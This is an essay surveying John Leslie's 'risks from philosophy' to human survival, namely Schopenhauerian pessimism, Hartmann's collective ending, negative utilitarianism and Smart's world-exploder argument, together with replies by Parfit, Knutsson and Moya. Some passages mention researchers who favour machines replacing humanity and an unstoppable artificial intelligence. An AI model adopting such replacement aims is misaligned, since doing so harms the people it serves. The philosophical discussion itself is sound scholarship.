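# Ethical and philosophical beliefs as threats to human survival

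## The beliefs that John Leslie listed as risks to human survival

Humans could go extinct through killing, through accident, or because everyone alive freely decided to have no children. Most research on human extinction deals with physical causes. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent academic review, lists climate change, environmental degradation, nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and engineered biology among the threats that humans now pose to themselves. Some philosophers also count certain beliefs as threats. They worry that a person who thinks human life is on the whole not worth having, or that nobody would lose anything if no more people came into existence, might cause an extinction or see no point in preventing one.

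John Leslie, who taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Ontario, listed ethical and philosophical beliefs that threaten human survival under their own heading, "Risks from philosophy", in *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996). Two chapters of the book survey the ways humanity might end, a third tries to judge how large the dangers are, and a fourth, "Why Prolong Human History?", turns to ethics. John Allemang, reviewing the book in *Quill and Quire*, noted how unusual it was for a philosopher to treat exploding supernovas with the same intellectual respect as arguments about ethical values.

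According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, Leslie's earlier book *Value and Existence* (1979) defended a Platonic theory that the cosmos might exist because it is ethically required, roughly because its existence is good. He then became interested in why the physical constants suit life. The lawyer and essayist John Reilly, in a 1998 review reprinted on *The Long View*, took him to be a theist and a Neoplatonist with a utilitarian ethics who thought moral claims were objectively true or false. Leslie therefore listed beliefs about the worth of human existence as someone who had defended a strong one himself for years.

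### The list

Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, listed the headings of Leslie's book in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). "Risks already well recognised" include nuclear, biological and chemical war, the loss of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. "Risks often unrecognised" are divided into natural and man-made. The natural risks include volcanoes, comets, a nearby supernova and an ice age caused by a cloud of interstellar matter. The man-made risks include genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers, annihilation by extraterrestrials, and physics experiments that might set off a new big bang or a change of state that destroys everything. Both groups end with "Something-we-know-not-what".

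Then come the risks from philosophy. Bracewell names four of them:

- threats associated with religions;
- "Schopenhauerian pessimism", after the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, which is the claim that life, or the world, is on the whole worse than nothing;
- negative utilitarianism, the family of views that put reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness, in some versions at any cost;
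- the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory about when it is rational to cooperate.

Bracewell introduces his four with the word "include", so the list may not be complete. In other writing from the same year, Leslie counted at least one more doctrine as a threat, the view that merely possible people, those who will exist only if we act in a certain way, have no claim on us. Relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a culture, person or standard, is not among Bracewell's four. But it is close to a position that Leslie did attack in the book, the ethics of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who traced moral judgement to human feeling. Reilly thought he had never seen a more intriguing argument against Hume's ethics. Someone who thinks that the value of human survival depends on how people happen to feel about it has nothing else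 to appeal to if people stop caring.

Religions and the prisoner's dilemma look out of place on Leslie's list. Religions can be included because a believer who is certain that God will not let humanity perish has less reason to guard against extinction, while one who longs for the last days may try to hasten them. Émile Torres, a later writer on extinction, raised both concerns in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Torres described the Islamic State as a group driven by an apocalyptic story, and complained that a large share of the world's people were preoccupied with the wrong apocalypses. Leslie's own reasons may have been different, since Bracewell found no mention in the book of the Bible's visions of the end, and considered this a gap.

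The prisoner's dilemma is a problem, and the dangerous belief is a common answer to it. Suppose each of two states can arm or disarm. Each scores 3 if both disarm and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever the rival does, arming scores one point more. A government that takes this as proof that arming is the only rational choice will arm, its rival will reason likewise, and both will score 1 when they could have scored 3. The last chapter of Leslie's book is titled "Prisoner's Dilemma and Nuclear Revenge", which suggests that he had nuclear retaliation in mind. A state threatens retaliation to deter an attack. Once the attack has come, retaliation saves nobody and may kill the survivors, yet a leader who believes that justice or consistency demands it will go ahead. Reilly gives the choice to answer a first strike with a second as an example of a decision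 that could determine whether humanity survives.

Leslie listed "unwillingness to rear children" first among the man-made disasters, next to genetic engineering, rather than under philosophy, where a reader might expect it. He evidently thought of it as something people do, for whatever reasons, and most couples who have one child or none are not acting on a theory. Reilly reports his point that humanity would be extinct by the year 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate. That date looks too early. German fertility in the mid-1990s implied that each generation would be about three fifths the size of the one before, and fourteen such generations would shrink the 5.7 billion people of 1996 to more than four million. The population would still be shrinking, however, and a philosophical belief that having children is wrong would also tend to lower the birth rate.

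### "Bad philosophy"

A month before his book came out, Leslie summarised it for a British weekly in *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996). Most of the article is about war, gases and germs, but Leslie also reports that several people working on artificial intelligence think it might be a good thing if machines replaced every human being. He suspects that "bad philosophy" plays a part in this view, since the machines might not be conscious. He writes that bad philosophy is "definitely present" in ethical theories on which the extinction of all intelligent life "would be no tragedy".

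John Leslie says that numerous philosophers now regard ethics as merely a way of reducing conflicts between people, if there are any people. On that view, a world without people contains no conflicts and so nothing for ethics to condemn. He says these philosophers also teach that people who would never exist if, say, the ozone layer failed cannot have anything so solid as a right to be born. Leslie calls such doctrines "yet another threat to our survival, assuming that anyone listened to philosophers."

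The closing condition seems to be a joke at the expense of his own profession, and it is also the weakest point of his argument. A doctrine threatens nobody if only a few hundred academics discuss it and none of them act on it. In the article, Leslie gives no example of a government, movement or person that one of these doctrines led to do something dangerous. The closest he comes is an unnamed expert who had announced that he was working towards replacing humans with computers.

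*Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) lists threats including nuclear war, runaway warming and risky physics. The list ends with "even the arguments" of philosophers who deny that we have any duty to keep humanity going, and Leslie thought there were many of them. By writing "even", he concedes that readers will find this item strange. More than a decade after his book, in *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, he was still urging people to resist philosophers who saw no tragedy in extinction.

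In the article, Leslie puts the risk of extinction within five centuries at 40 per cent. He raised it from a first guess of 5 per cent because of the doomsday argument, due to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. About one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so our place in human history is quite ordinary if humanity dies out soon but very early if it goes on to fill the galaxy. On this argument, we should therefore lean towards the shorter future. Leslie was slightly more optimistic in the book, and Bracewell quotes him as inclined to put the chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". He also expected the danger to pass. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* cites his remark that the next century and a half would be "a period of grave danger", with an excellent chance of many further millennia for a humanity that came through it. These estimates cover all risks combined,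 and neither the article nor Bracewell's account of the book gives a separate figure for the risks from philosophy.

Bracewell was annoyed that Leslie had not calculated a total from his separate risks. Leslie's excuse was that the total could not exceed 100 per cent. Bracewell pointed out that separate probabilities can be combined by standard actuarial methods. With ten hypothetical independent risks of 5 per cent each, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent, so the combined risk is 40.1 per cent, and adding more risks could never take it past 100 per cent.

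Adding beliefs to this sum as an eleventh item would count the same deaths twice. A pessimist who released an engineered virus would already appear in Leslie's catalogue under biological warfare, and a government that let the planet overheat because it gave no weight to future people would appear under the greenhouse effect. A belief increases one of the other risks. If it raised one of the ten from 5 to 6 per cent, the total would go from 40.1 to 40.8 per cent. Leslie's decision not to give a figure is therefore easier to defend than Bracewell's complaint suggests, although readers can't tell whether he thought the effect was large or tiny.

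### False beliefs and dangerous beliefs

When Leslie calls a doctrine both "bad philosophy" and a threat, he claims that it is false and that people's belief in it makes extinction more likely, and neither claim implies the other.

A false belief may be harmless because hardly anyone holds it or because its holders never act on it. It may even protect us. For example, a population that wrongly believed its ancestors' ghosts would torment any generation that let the line die out would make sure to have children. A true belief, on the other hand, might be dangerous. If pessimists are right that life is on the whole worse than nothing, one of them could still take up a weapon because of that belief.

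Showing that negative utilitarianism is false requires arguments about suffering and happiness, however many people accept it, but showing that it is dangerous requires facts about the people who accept it, such as whether it moves them to act and whether they have the means to do so.

The danger of a belief is also a poor argument that it is false, at least against some opponents. In *Human Extinction in the Pessimist Tradition*, a thesis at the University of Western Ontario, Moya observes that philosophers who study threats to the species accept that human life is good and that we should promote it, while philosophical pessimists reject this. A pessimist told that his view endangers humanity can answer that he would not regret the result. By using the word "risk" in his heading, Leslie assumes that the pessimist is wrong. This is fair, since a survey of dangers has to assume that something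 is worth protecting, but it means that the heading does not answer the pessimist.

Many people would conclude that a theory is mistaken somewhere if it implied that killing everyone painlessly would be right. This respectable argument may look similar to a prediction that believers will act on the theory, but it concerns only what the theory implies, and it would be just as strong if nobody had ever believed the theory. It doesn't support any prediction about what believers will do. They often fail to draw the conclusions their theories imply, and they occasionally draw conclusions the theories don't imply.

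### Four ways a belief could lead to extinction

If someone holds one of these beliefs and it affects what they do, it could lead to extinction in four main ways. These differ most in how many people would have to be persuaded.

A person or small group might decide that humanity ought to end and try to end it. Very few people need to hold this belief, but they must hold it strongly enough to try to kill everyone, and they need a weapon capable of it. Leslie thought genetic engineering was bringing such weapons closer. He wrote that new diseases could be made by splicing genes and then spread through the air, and that an aggressor's own vaccines might fail.

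People might stop having children because they think it wrong or see no reason to carry on. This could end humanity without anyone being violent or especially capable, but only if nearly everyone agreed, and kept agreeing until no one alive could still have a child. A small dissenting community that kept up its numbers would be enough to save the species.

People might neglect to prevent a catastrophe because their ethics gives them little reason to act. According to Reilly, Leslie argued that survival might require a deliberate decision by leaders, perhaps one with heavy costs now and benefits much later, such as rebuilding an economy to limit warming. Leslie thought the leading ethical theories gave no rational grounds for making such a decision. His chief example was John Rawls, who wrote the influential *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Leslie objected that Rawls confined ethics to fairness,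 which requires equal treatment but does not imply that a large population is better than a small one, or better than none.

Ministers and voters can endanger human survival by disregarding future generations, even if none of them wishes for extinction. The belief that justifies this may only ease the consciences of people who would have done it anyway. Politicians neglect distant dangers for many reasons unrelated to Rawls, so it is hard to tell how much of the neglect comes from philosophy. The publisher's description of *The end of the world* blames politicians "and indeed philosophers" for ignoring the dangers to future generations, without saying whether one group learned this from the other.

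People might build machines to replace humanity because they believe the machines would be worthier heirs. As with killing, a few believers would be enough, but these believers would need expertise and a great deal of money, and unlike killers they could work openly. In 1996, Leslie could cite a few enthusiasts for the idea.

Combinations are possible as well. A fanatic with a virus is more likely to succeed where a government has declined to pay for vaccines.

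### Going extinct and being extinct

A person can judge two parts of extinction separately. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any deaths, pain and fear. Being extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no humans. Dying and being dead differ in much the same way, since someone may dread a painful death but not mind the thought of no longer existing, or the reverse.

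Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible if it meant the violent death of billions, but people disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would also be bad. Some philosophers think it would be a further loss, and perhaps the greater part of what makes extinction bad. The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all future generations. Others think the absence of humans would be neither good nor bad, since nobody would be there to miss anything. A third group thinks it would be better than humanity continuing, though most of them are as horrified by mass killing as anyone else.

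Leslie's disagreement with philosophers who see no tragedy in extinction is chiefly about whether being extinct is bad. Philosophers who are indifferent to an empty world can still regard any violent extinction as a catastrophe and work hard to prevent it, because it would kill everyone alive. But they don't count the loss of people who would never exist as a further reason, so they may give prevention less weight than Parfit would when it requires large sacrifices and the danger is small.

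His indifference matters most when extinction involves no killing. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the last generation might have a hard old age, with nobody younger to look after them, but no one would die early. Someone who cares only about how extinction happens would find little to object to besides that hardship, while someone who agrees with Parfit would think the extinction one of the worst things that could happen.

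Replacement by machines is hard to classify, because human extinction would then not leave the world empty. In the article, Leslie objected to theories on which the end of "all intelligent life" would not matter, but people who want machines to succeed us would answer that they mean to preserve intelligent life. On Leslie's view, whether they would preserve anything of value depends on whether the machines are conscious.

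## Pessimism about the value of life

Leslie named the pessimist entry on his list after Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), who argued in *The World as Will and Representation* that life is worse than nothing. The first volume came out in 1818, and a second added new arguments in 1844.

### Schopenhauer's case against life

Schopenhauer thought that everything that exists is at bottom will, by which he meant a striving with no final goal. Each person is one appearance of it. The philosopher Byron Simmons, in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, reconstructs the case against happiness that Schopenhauer built on this idea. It runs roughly like this:

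1. To strive for something, a person must lack it, and a lack they have not yet filled is painful. Hunger is the plainest example.
2. Getting the thing ends the desire, and the pleasure ends with it. Since the striving has no final goal, a new desire soon takes its place.
3. If no new desire comes, the striving goes on without an object. People feel this as boredom, which Schopenhauer thought as tormenting as need. Life therefore swings "back and forth like a pendulum between pain and boredom".
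4. Pleasure is only the relief of noticing that a pain or need has gone, so there is no positive state between pain and boredom.
5. Lasting happiness is therefore impossible and cannot be the purpose of life. Nothing else about human life makes it preferable to not existing.

People can want good weather without suffering when it rains, so wanting does not seem to hurt in itself. Simmons replies that Schopenhauer meant an active struggle to fill a need, not an idle wish. Schopenhauer's claim that all pleasure is relief is harder to defend. Someone can enjoy the smell of cooking from the next room without having wanted it, and the pleasure of dancing comes during the dance, not when it stops. If some pleasures are real, a pessimist has to show that pains outweigh them, and Schopenhauer had no method for adding up the two. He worried that a list of miseries would sound like mere declamation.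 He also assumed that only pleasure and pain count, but a person may think a painful life worth living because of what they achieved in it.

His second volume relies less on the claim about pleasure. He argued that people labour for decades and get only a short postponement of death and a few moments free of desire, so life is "a business that does not cover its costs". Simmons reads this as an argument that people overrate what life gives them. Even if they do, life need not be worse than nothing, just as a house can be good even if its owner overrates it.

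Schopenhauer argued that the world's non-existence would be preferable to its existence because every life contains some pain that no good repays. He thought it beside the point whether the world contains more good than evil, since the happiness of thousands does not undo the tortured death of one person, and a person's being well today does not undo their pain last year. As Simmons interprets him, a good can repay an evil only if the same person experiences both at the same time. Schopenhauer concluded that "we should be sorry rather than glad about the existence of the world", and that this would still be true if it contained a hundred times less evil.

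However, parents suffer gladly for their children, and patients accept painful treatment for the sake of their later health. Most people would say that the good makes up for the suffering in both cases. Simmons suggests that Schopenhauer could appeal to the case of infants, who feel pain before they can accept it for the sake of anything. Every life does then include some suffering that the person never agreed to. But this supports pessimism only if a baby's colic can make eighty happy years regrettable, and people who find that absurd have good reason to reject the premise.

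Critics have often blamed Schopenhauer's pessimism on his temperament rather than his premises. Friedrich Nietzsche, who admired him, accused him of turning his own misery into a law for everyone. In *Philosophical Pessimism*, Cameron Smith (2014) argues that the arguments should be judged on their merits. He rejects the main one because he thinks it misdescribes life, finds another more plausible, and concludes that nobody can definitively settle whether pessimism is true of the actual world.

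### Why Schopenhauer did not recommend suicide or killing

In one essay, Schopenhauer wrote that it would be much better if the sun could no more produce life on the earth than on the moon. He nevertheless rejected murder, suicide, infanticide and sterilisation.

Christopher Janaway (2025), in *Schopenhauer and anti-natalism*, explains why Schopenhauer thought suicide was an error. Schopenhauer believed that the will lies outside time and survives the death of any individual, so suicide destroys one appearance of the will but not the striving itself. He thought that only a change in a living person's mind could end that striving. Someone who fully understands the suffering of the world, or goes through enough of it, may stop willing altogether, which he considered the closest thing to a highest good. He compared a suicidal person to a patient who breaks off a painful operation that could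 have cured him. He also considered infanticide and sterilisation errors, because only living people can reach this understanding.

Schopenhauer also objected to killing on moral grounds. He based morality on compassion, and he thought murder was wrong because the murderer overrides another person's will. He also could not consistently have told humanity that it had a duty to die out, because he thought the word "ought" meant nothing without a threat of punishment or a promise of reward, and that people acquire duties only by agreeing to them. His one exception was the duty of parents to look after a child they have brought into the world.

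Schopenhauer suggested that if people decided whether to have children by reason alone, without sexual desire, they would feel too much compassion for the next generation to have any. Janaway argues that Schopenhauer still did not consider compassion a decisive reason against having children, because some descendant might reach the insight that ends the will. If everyone became an ascetic and gave up sex, humanity would die out slowly and voluntarily.

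Leslie claimed that Schopenhauer's pessimism would encourage a person in power to pull a lever that ended humanity. In *Pessimism and Human Extinction* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Moya calls this a mistake and says that no pessimist would pull the lever.

Moya is right about Schopenhauer, but Schopenhauer's restraint depends partly on doctrines that few readers share. Smith argues that, even if the world were as Schopenhauer describes it, his philosophy would give nobody a good reason not to commit suicide. A reader who accepts his verdict on life but doesn't believe that the will survives death loses Schopenhauer's main objection to suicide. The main objection to killing others is then that they want to live, but Schopenhauer called people's attachment to life foolish, and a reader who agreed might not feel bound by that objection. Leslie's lever-puller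 would have misread Schopenhauer, but would still be dangerous.

### Hartmann's common decision

Eduard von Hartmann (1842–1906) went further and thought a future generation might decide together to end humanity. In his *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), he objected to Schopenhauer's claim that pleasure is only relief, because some pleasures last longer and more evenly than relief would. Since he therefore could not rely on Schopenhauer's proof that happiness is impossible, he argued instead that three illusions make life seem desirable: that people are already happy, that they will be happy after death, and that humanity will be happy in the future.

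According to Moya's essay, Hartmann thought that education and philosophical debate could dispel these illusions, and claimed that people grow more discontented with life as they become more educated. He thought that once humanity saw through all three illusions, it would decide collectively whether, when and how to end its existence. This is the clearest historical case of a pessimist turning his judgment of life into a plan of action.

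The programme is much less threatening if the decision must be unanimous, since a single dissenting community could then block it. If a majority could decide for everyone, the minority would lose their lives, or their chance to have children, against their will. Moya denies that Hartmann's view allows a majority to impose the decision, and thinks the conditions for a voluntary end are unlikely ever to be met.

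Moya (2021), in *Human extinction*, answers "yes, but not yet" to the question of whether people should welcome human extinction. Moya argues that pessimists can consistently support efforts to prevent nuclear war, asteroid impacts and pandemics, because these would end humanity without anyone having understood or chosen it. A government that accepted this argument would have some reason to pay for vaccines.

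Pessimists also disagree about what should follow from their verdict. *Aniquilación y extinción* (2026), an article in Spanish, compares Hartmann with Philipp Mainländer, another nineteenth-century pessimist, and the later German writer Ulrich Horstmann. All three judge existence the same way but reach significantly different conclusions about how to find redemption from it.

### Leslie's evidence and his reply

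Simon Knutsson's *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?* (2016) quotes two passages on other philosophers' views from Leslie's book. Leslie writes that philosophers who discuss whether a benevolent God made the universe "regularly point out" that the world might be an ethical disaster because of all the misery in it (p. 172), and that scores of professional philosophers "recognize no moral call to keep the human race in existence" (p. 184).

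Neither passage shows that many philosophers were pessimists. Someone may cite the world's misery to argue that no benevolent God created it and still be glad to be alive. A philosopher who sees no moral reason to keep humanity going may be indifferent to its end. Knutsson gives better examples, such as Joseph Mendola, a professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, who wrote in 2006 that "our real world is in fact worse than nothing". David Benatar, the best-known living antinatalist, has written that it would be better if no new people came into existence and humanity died out as a result. Such statements show that the view has serious defenders, but not how many.

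Leslie had already argued against the pessimists in *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983), where he claimed that the Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if all life on it had died. Some of his opponents thought lifelessness preferable "since living can be nasty". That reason is too weak as stated, because living can be nasty even if most lives are good. They would have to show that the nastiness is unavoidable, as Schopenhauer tried to, or that nothing could outweigh it.

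### Parfit on whether history has been worth it

In a passage of *On What Matters* (2011) that Knutsson quotes at length, Derek Parfit imagined learning that an asteroid was about to end human history, and asked whether it would have been better if no humans had ever existed. He was weakly inclined to think that the past had been worth it, but added that "this may be wishful thinking". Knutsson suspects that Parfit would have been more pessimistic if he had counted the suffering of animals.

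Parfit thought that whether human history is good or bad overall makes no difference to what people should do now. If the past was worth −100 and the future will be worth +10, human history will total −90, and it would have been better if it had never begun. But stopping now would leave the total at −100, so it would still be better to carry on.

Parfit also thought that the future could be much better than the past. Many pessimists, he wrote, assumed that the nature of human life is fixed. That assumption may have been reasonable for the Buddha and some ancient Greeks, but by the mid-nineteenth century it should have been clear that human existence could change radically. He gave the discovery of anaesthetics as an example, and he expected that people would soon be able to prevent most human suffering.

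Hartmann would have called this the third illusion. Schopenhauer could have replied that anaesthetics remove pain but not the wanting that causes it, and that a person with nothing left to want will be bored. That reply relies on his claims that striving always hurts and that pleasure is only relief. If pleasure can be more than relief, medicine and politics partly determine how happy people can become, and the past is a poor guide to it. Knutsson accepts that nobody can simply assume a bad present means a bad future, because future technology and minds may be very different from today's.

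Parfit went further and argued that people need not know that the future is likely to be worth it. It may be enough that the future might be worth it, or that the near future will be, and they can leave the rest to their descendants. Even if the next few generations had lives worse than nothing, those generations might choose to bear this for the sake of a good later future. Parfit accepted that if the whole future would be bad, it would be best for human history to end soon, and that people could end it by not having children. But he thought the further future clearly might be good, and he concluded that what matters most now is to avoid ending human history.

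### Knutsson's objections

Knutsson objects that many of the people who would bear these burdens could never agree to them. Some children die in terrible ways before they can form a view on whether they should have existed, and some adults come to wish they had never been born. He concludes that Parfit must think the continuation of humanity is important enough to justify suffering without consent. This is a fair objection to Parfit's argument about a bleak near future. Parfit could drop the appeal to consent and say that a good future for a great many people justifies some suffering that nobody agreed to. Most parents accept something similar when they decide to have a child, since they know the child may suffer badly.

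Knutsson also doubts that everyone can safely leave the question to their descendants. Antinatalists can't expect later generations to act on antinatalism, because people who oppose having children tend not to have any.

His main objection is that Parfit ignores the harm that humans could do if they carry on. They might create a future much worse than an empty world, for example through a tyrannical world government, economic competition or an artificial intelligence that nobody can stop. This could happen even if the next few generations had wonderful lives. Suppose there is an even chance that the future will be worth +10 or −30. It might be worth it, but its expected value is −10, so Parfit's test is too weak.

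Knutsson believes that the expected value of the future is negative, but he gives no probabilities. If the two outcomes were equally likely and worth +30 and −10 instead, the expected value would be +10. His list of possible disasters shows that Parfit needs to estimate the probabilities, but Knutsson also needs to estimate them to support his own claim.

### From a bad past to an ending

A pessimist who has established that life has been bad so far still has to show that the future will be worse than nothing. They could argue, like Schopenhauer, that misery is part of human nature, but this depends on his doubtful account of pleasure. They could estimate the probability that the future will be bad, but nobody can do this reliably for the far future. Or they could say that some suffering is so bad that no amount of good can make up for it. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius said he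 could not see how beauty or other people's happiness could counterbalance a child being slowly tormented to death. Some horrors of this kind will almost certainly happen soon, so on this view the future would be worse than nothing however happy everyone else became. This argument depends entirely on a moral theory that gives priority to suffering, not on whether life has been bad on the whole so far.

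The pessimist also has to show that human extinction would bring about the empty world they prefer. Schopenhauer's judgement covered animals, and most animals would still be here if humans died out. Humans would no longer harm them, but they would still starve and eat one another. Knutsson mentions the philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that biotechnology will one day phase out suffering throughout the living world. A pessimist who thought this even slightly possible would have a reason to want humans to survive long enough to try it.

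Finally, even if an empty world would be better, a pessimist needs a view about what they may do to bring it about. Knutsson thinks people may argue that others should stop having children, or that humanity should not spend resources on its own survival, but he rules out violence. He would rather put the effort into making the future less bad. Refusing to spend on survival is the neglect that Leslie feared, and it could lead to the deaths of people who want to go on living, so it needs a stronger justification than a free decision not to have children does. Schopenhauer, Hartmann as Moya reads him, and Knutsson all reject killing people against their will. None of them derives this from the claim that life is bad, so a person could accept their pessimism without rejecting such killing.

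## Negative utilitarianism and the destruction of the world

Unlike pessimism, negative utilitarianism is a theory of what people should do. The remark that started the debate about it was much milder, but the strictest form of the theory would make killing everyone a duty if that left less suffering than any alternative.

### Popper's remark and Smart's reply

Karl Popper gave his view of suffering in the notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defense of liberal democracy against Plato, Hegel and Marx. In the wording of later editions, he thought that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar appeal on behalf of a man who is already doing well. He also denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, especially another person's pain. He proposed replacing "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", and wanted people to share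 unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a food shortage, as equally as possible.

Popper meant this as a rule for governments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he feared rulers who set out to make people happy, because they would impose their own idea of happiness and excuse present misery as necessary to achieve it. He thought voters could more easily agree on fighting poverty, unemployment, war and disease. He listed the principle with two others, tolerance towards the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, and said it was not the only fundamental principle of public policy.

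R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism in a two-page article, *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Smart also named the view. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none, so a ruler who aimed only to minimise suffering would have a duty to use it. Smart thought everyone would call this wicked, and that a utilitarian who counts happiness could explain why, because many of the lives destroyed would probably have contained a good deal of happiness.

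He drew similar conclusions about single killings. A painless murder would benefit the victim, and it would be irrational for friends to grieve out of sympathy. If murder without rules threatened to cause chaos, the state could issue licences. Even a painful murder might be justified, since a lifetime of toothache and illness usually involves more suffering than a quick stabbing.

Smart admitted that his example did not quite work against Popper, who could call the "benevolent world-exploder" intolerant or tyrannical. He answered that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one alive to suffer. This answer assumes that Popper's other principles matter only as ways of reducing suffering. Popper's claim that all moral urgency comes from the urgency of suffering gives that assumption some support. But Popper also wrote that people should treat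 the moral decisions of others with respect, and someone who accepts that for its own sake can condemn the ruler and still put suffering first in ordinary politics. Smart's argument is decisive only against people whose sole principle is to reduce suffering.

### How much weight suffering gets

Negative utilitarians disagree about how far suffering comes first, and the main versions give very different verdicts on an empty world:

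- The absolute version counts only suffering. An act is right if no available alternative would lead to less suffering, and happiness has no weight at all. This is the version that Smart attacked.
- Weighted versions count both happiness and suffering, but multiply suffering by some number greater than one.
- Threshold versions allow happiness to outweigh mild pains, but hold that some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness could outweigh it.

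Suppose a world's future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering, and the alternative is an empty world, which scores 0. Classical utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness, scores the populated world at +900. Absolute negative utilitarianism counts only the suffering, so it scores the populated world at −100 and ranks the empty world as better.

A weighted version multiplies suffering by *w*, so the world scores 1,000 − 100*w*. A weight of 2 gives +800, and a weight of 10 gives 0, a tie with the empty world. The empty world is better whenever the weight exceeds the ratio of happiness to suffering. If the world contained 800 units of suffering instead of 100, a weight of 1.3 would be enough.

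On a threshold version, the result depends on what the 100 units of suffering consist of. If they are all hay fever and stubbed toes, the world could still score +900. If they include one person being tortured to death, the empty world is better, even if the other world contained a billion units of happiness.

These weights mean little without a way to compare units of suffering with units of happiness. A classical utilitarian who counts an hour of torture as 10,000 units may reach the same verdicts as a weighted negative utilitarian who counts it as 1,000 and multiplies by ten. They might then differ only in how they put the same judgment into numbers. The absolute version can't be rewritten this way, because it gives happiness no weight, and assigning any finite number of units to suffering would still leave happiness with some.

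In a case that Knutsson takes from the philosopher David Pearce, the world has become a paradise, but its inhabitants will still feel some mild, brief pain if they live on. Absolute negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill them all instantly and painlessly.

### Why Leslie would count it as a risk

Bracewell's review doesn't give Leslie's reasons for listing the view, but Smart's example of the ruler suggests some. A pessimist would have to forecast the whole future to justify destroying the world, but an absolute negative utilitarian only has to know that someone will suffer, even from a toothache, to have a duty to destroy it. Believers also need not hate anyone, and people who are especially moved by suffering are the most likely to find the view attractive.

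Negative utilitarianism can also lead people to neglect human survival. A government that gave happiness no weight would spend money on preventing human extinction only if the extinction would be painful or survival would reduce suffering in the long run.

Weighted versions are much less threatening. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, an empty world is better only if the future will contain more than half as much suffering as happiness. Anyone who expects that much suffering is already close to pessimism, so most of the danger comes from their forecast. Leslie's entry is therefore most convincing as a warning about the absolute and threshold versions.

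### Knutsson's comparison with classical utilitarianism

Many philosophers have used Smart's argument to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of classical utilitarianism. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson (2017) argues that this is a mistake, because classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that a classical utilitarian could not object to painlessly killing everyone alive if new, equally happy people replaced them. If the replacements were even slightly better off in total, classical utilitarianism would require the killing. The replacements might be genetically altered animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. Knutsson complains that philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since, while they keep repeating Smart's.

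A ruler in the world described above might have three options:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Absolute negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 1,000 | 100 | +900 | −100 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 1,200 | 250 | +950 | −250 |

The classical utilitarian has to kill everyone and replace them, for a gain of 50 units. If leaving the world empty were not an option, the absolute negative utilitarian would spare everyone, because replacing them would more than double the suffering. Knutsson uses cases like this to show that each theory sometimes requires a mass killing that the other forbids.

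Classical utilitarians might have to kill everyone even without replacements. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, thought a classical utilitarian would have to be a pessimist like Schopenhauer to destroy the world. Knutsson replies that a negative total for the future would be enough, even if the people alive now were mostly happy. Animals could make the total negative. He cites two specialists, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat 3 and Shields gave them −8. Knutsson thinks Norwood's scores are too optimistic. If two experts can differ by 11 points about chickens, nobody can be very confident about whether the total for all sentient life is above zero, and a classical utilitarian's verdict on ending it depends on that.

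Knutsson then argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. People generally accept that a vet may put down an animal in agony, that a police officer may shoot someone who is about to kill, and that soldiers may kill to prevent worse violence, but not that someone may be killed to make room for a happier person. But the animal is suffering and the officer's target is an attacker, whereas most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither in agony nor dangerous, and want to live. A closer comparison would be killing a healthy person because their descendants might suffer, which few people would accept.

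Knutsson also defends the absolute version more directly by denying, much as Schopenhauer did, that happiness in the classical sense exists. During what people usually count as the peaks of a life, such as major accomplishments, he has mainly felt relief, and he can't recall ever having an experience that was better than neutral. If he is right about everyone, the 1,000 units of happiness in the example don't exist, and classical utilitarians should also score the world at −100. He thinks that he and people who report positive experiences disagree about how to classify experiences, and he doesn't insist that they remember theirs wrongly. He is unsure what more anyone can say. Readers who are confident that they have enjoyed something therefore have little reason to accept this defence.

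The comparison mostly succeeds as a reply to classical utilitarians, who can't reject negative utilitarianism merely because it would sometimes require killing everyone, since their own theory would too. But Smart concluded that killing everyone would be wicked, and the comparison gives no reason to doubt that. Someone who agrees with Smart and is convinced by Knutsson should reject both theories, or add a rule against killing innocent people to whichever one they keep. Knutsson claims only that the argument gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

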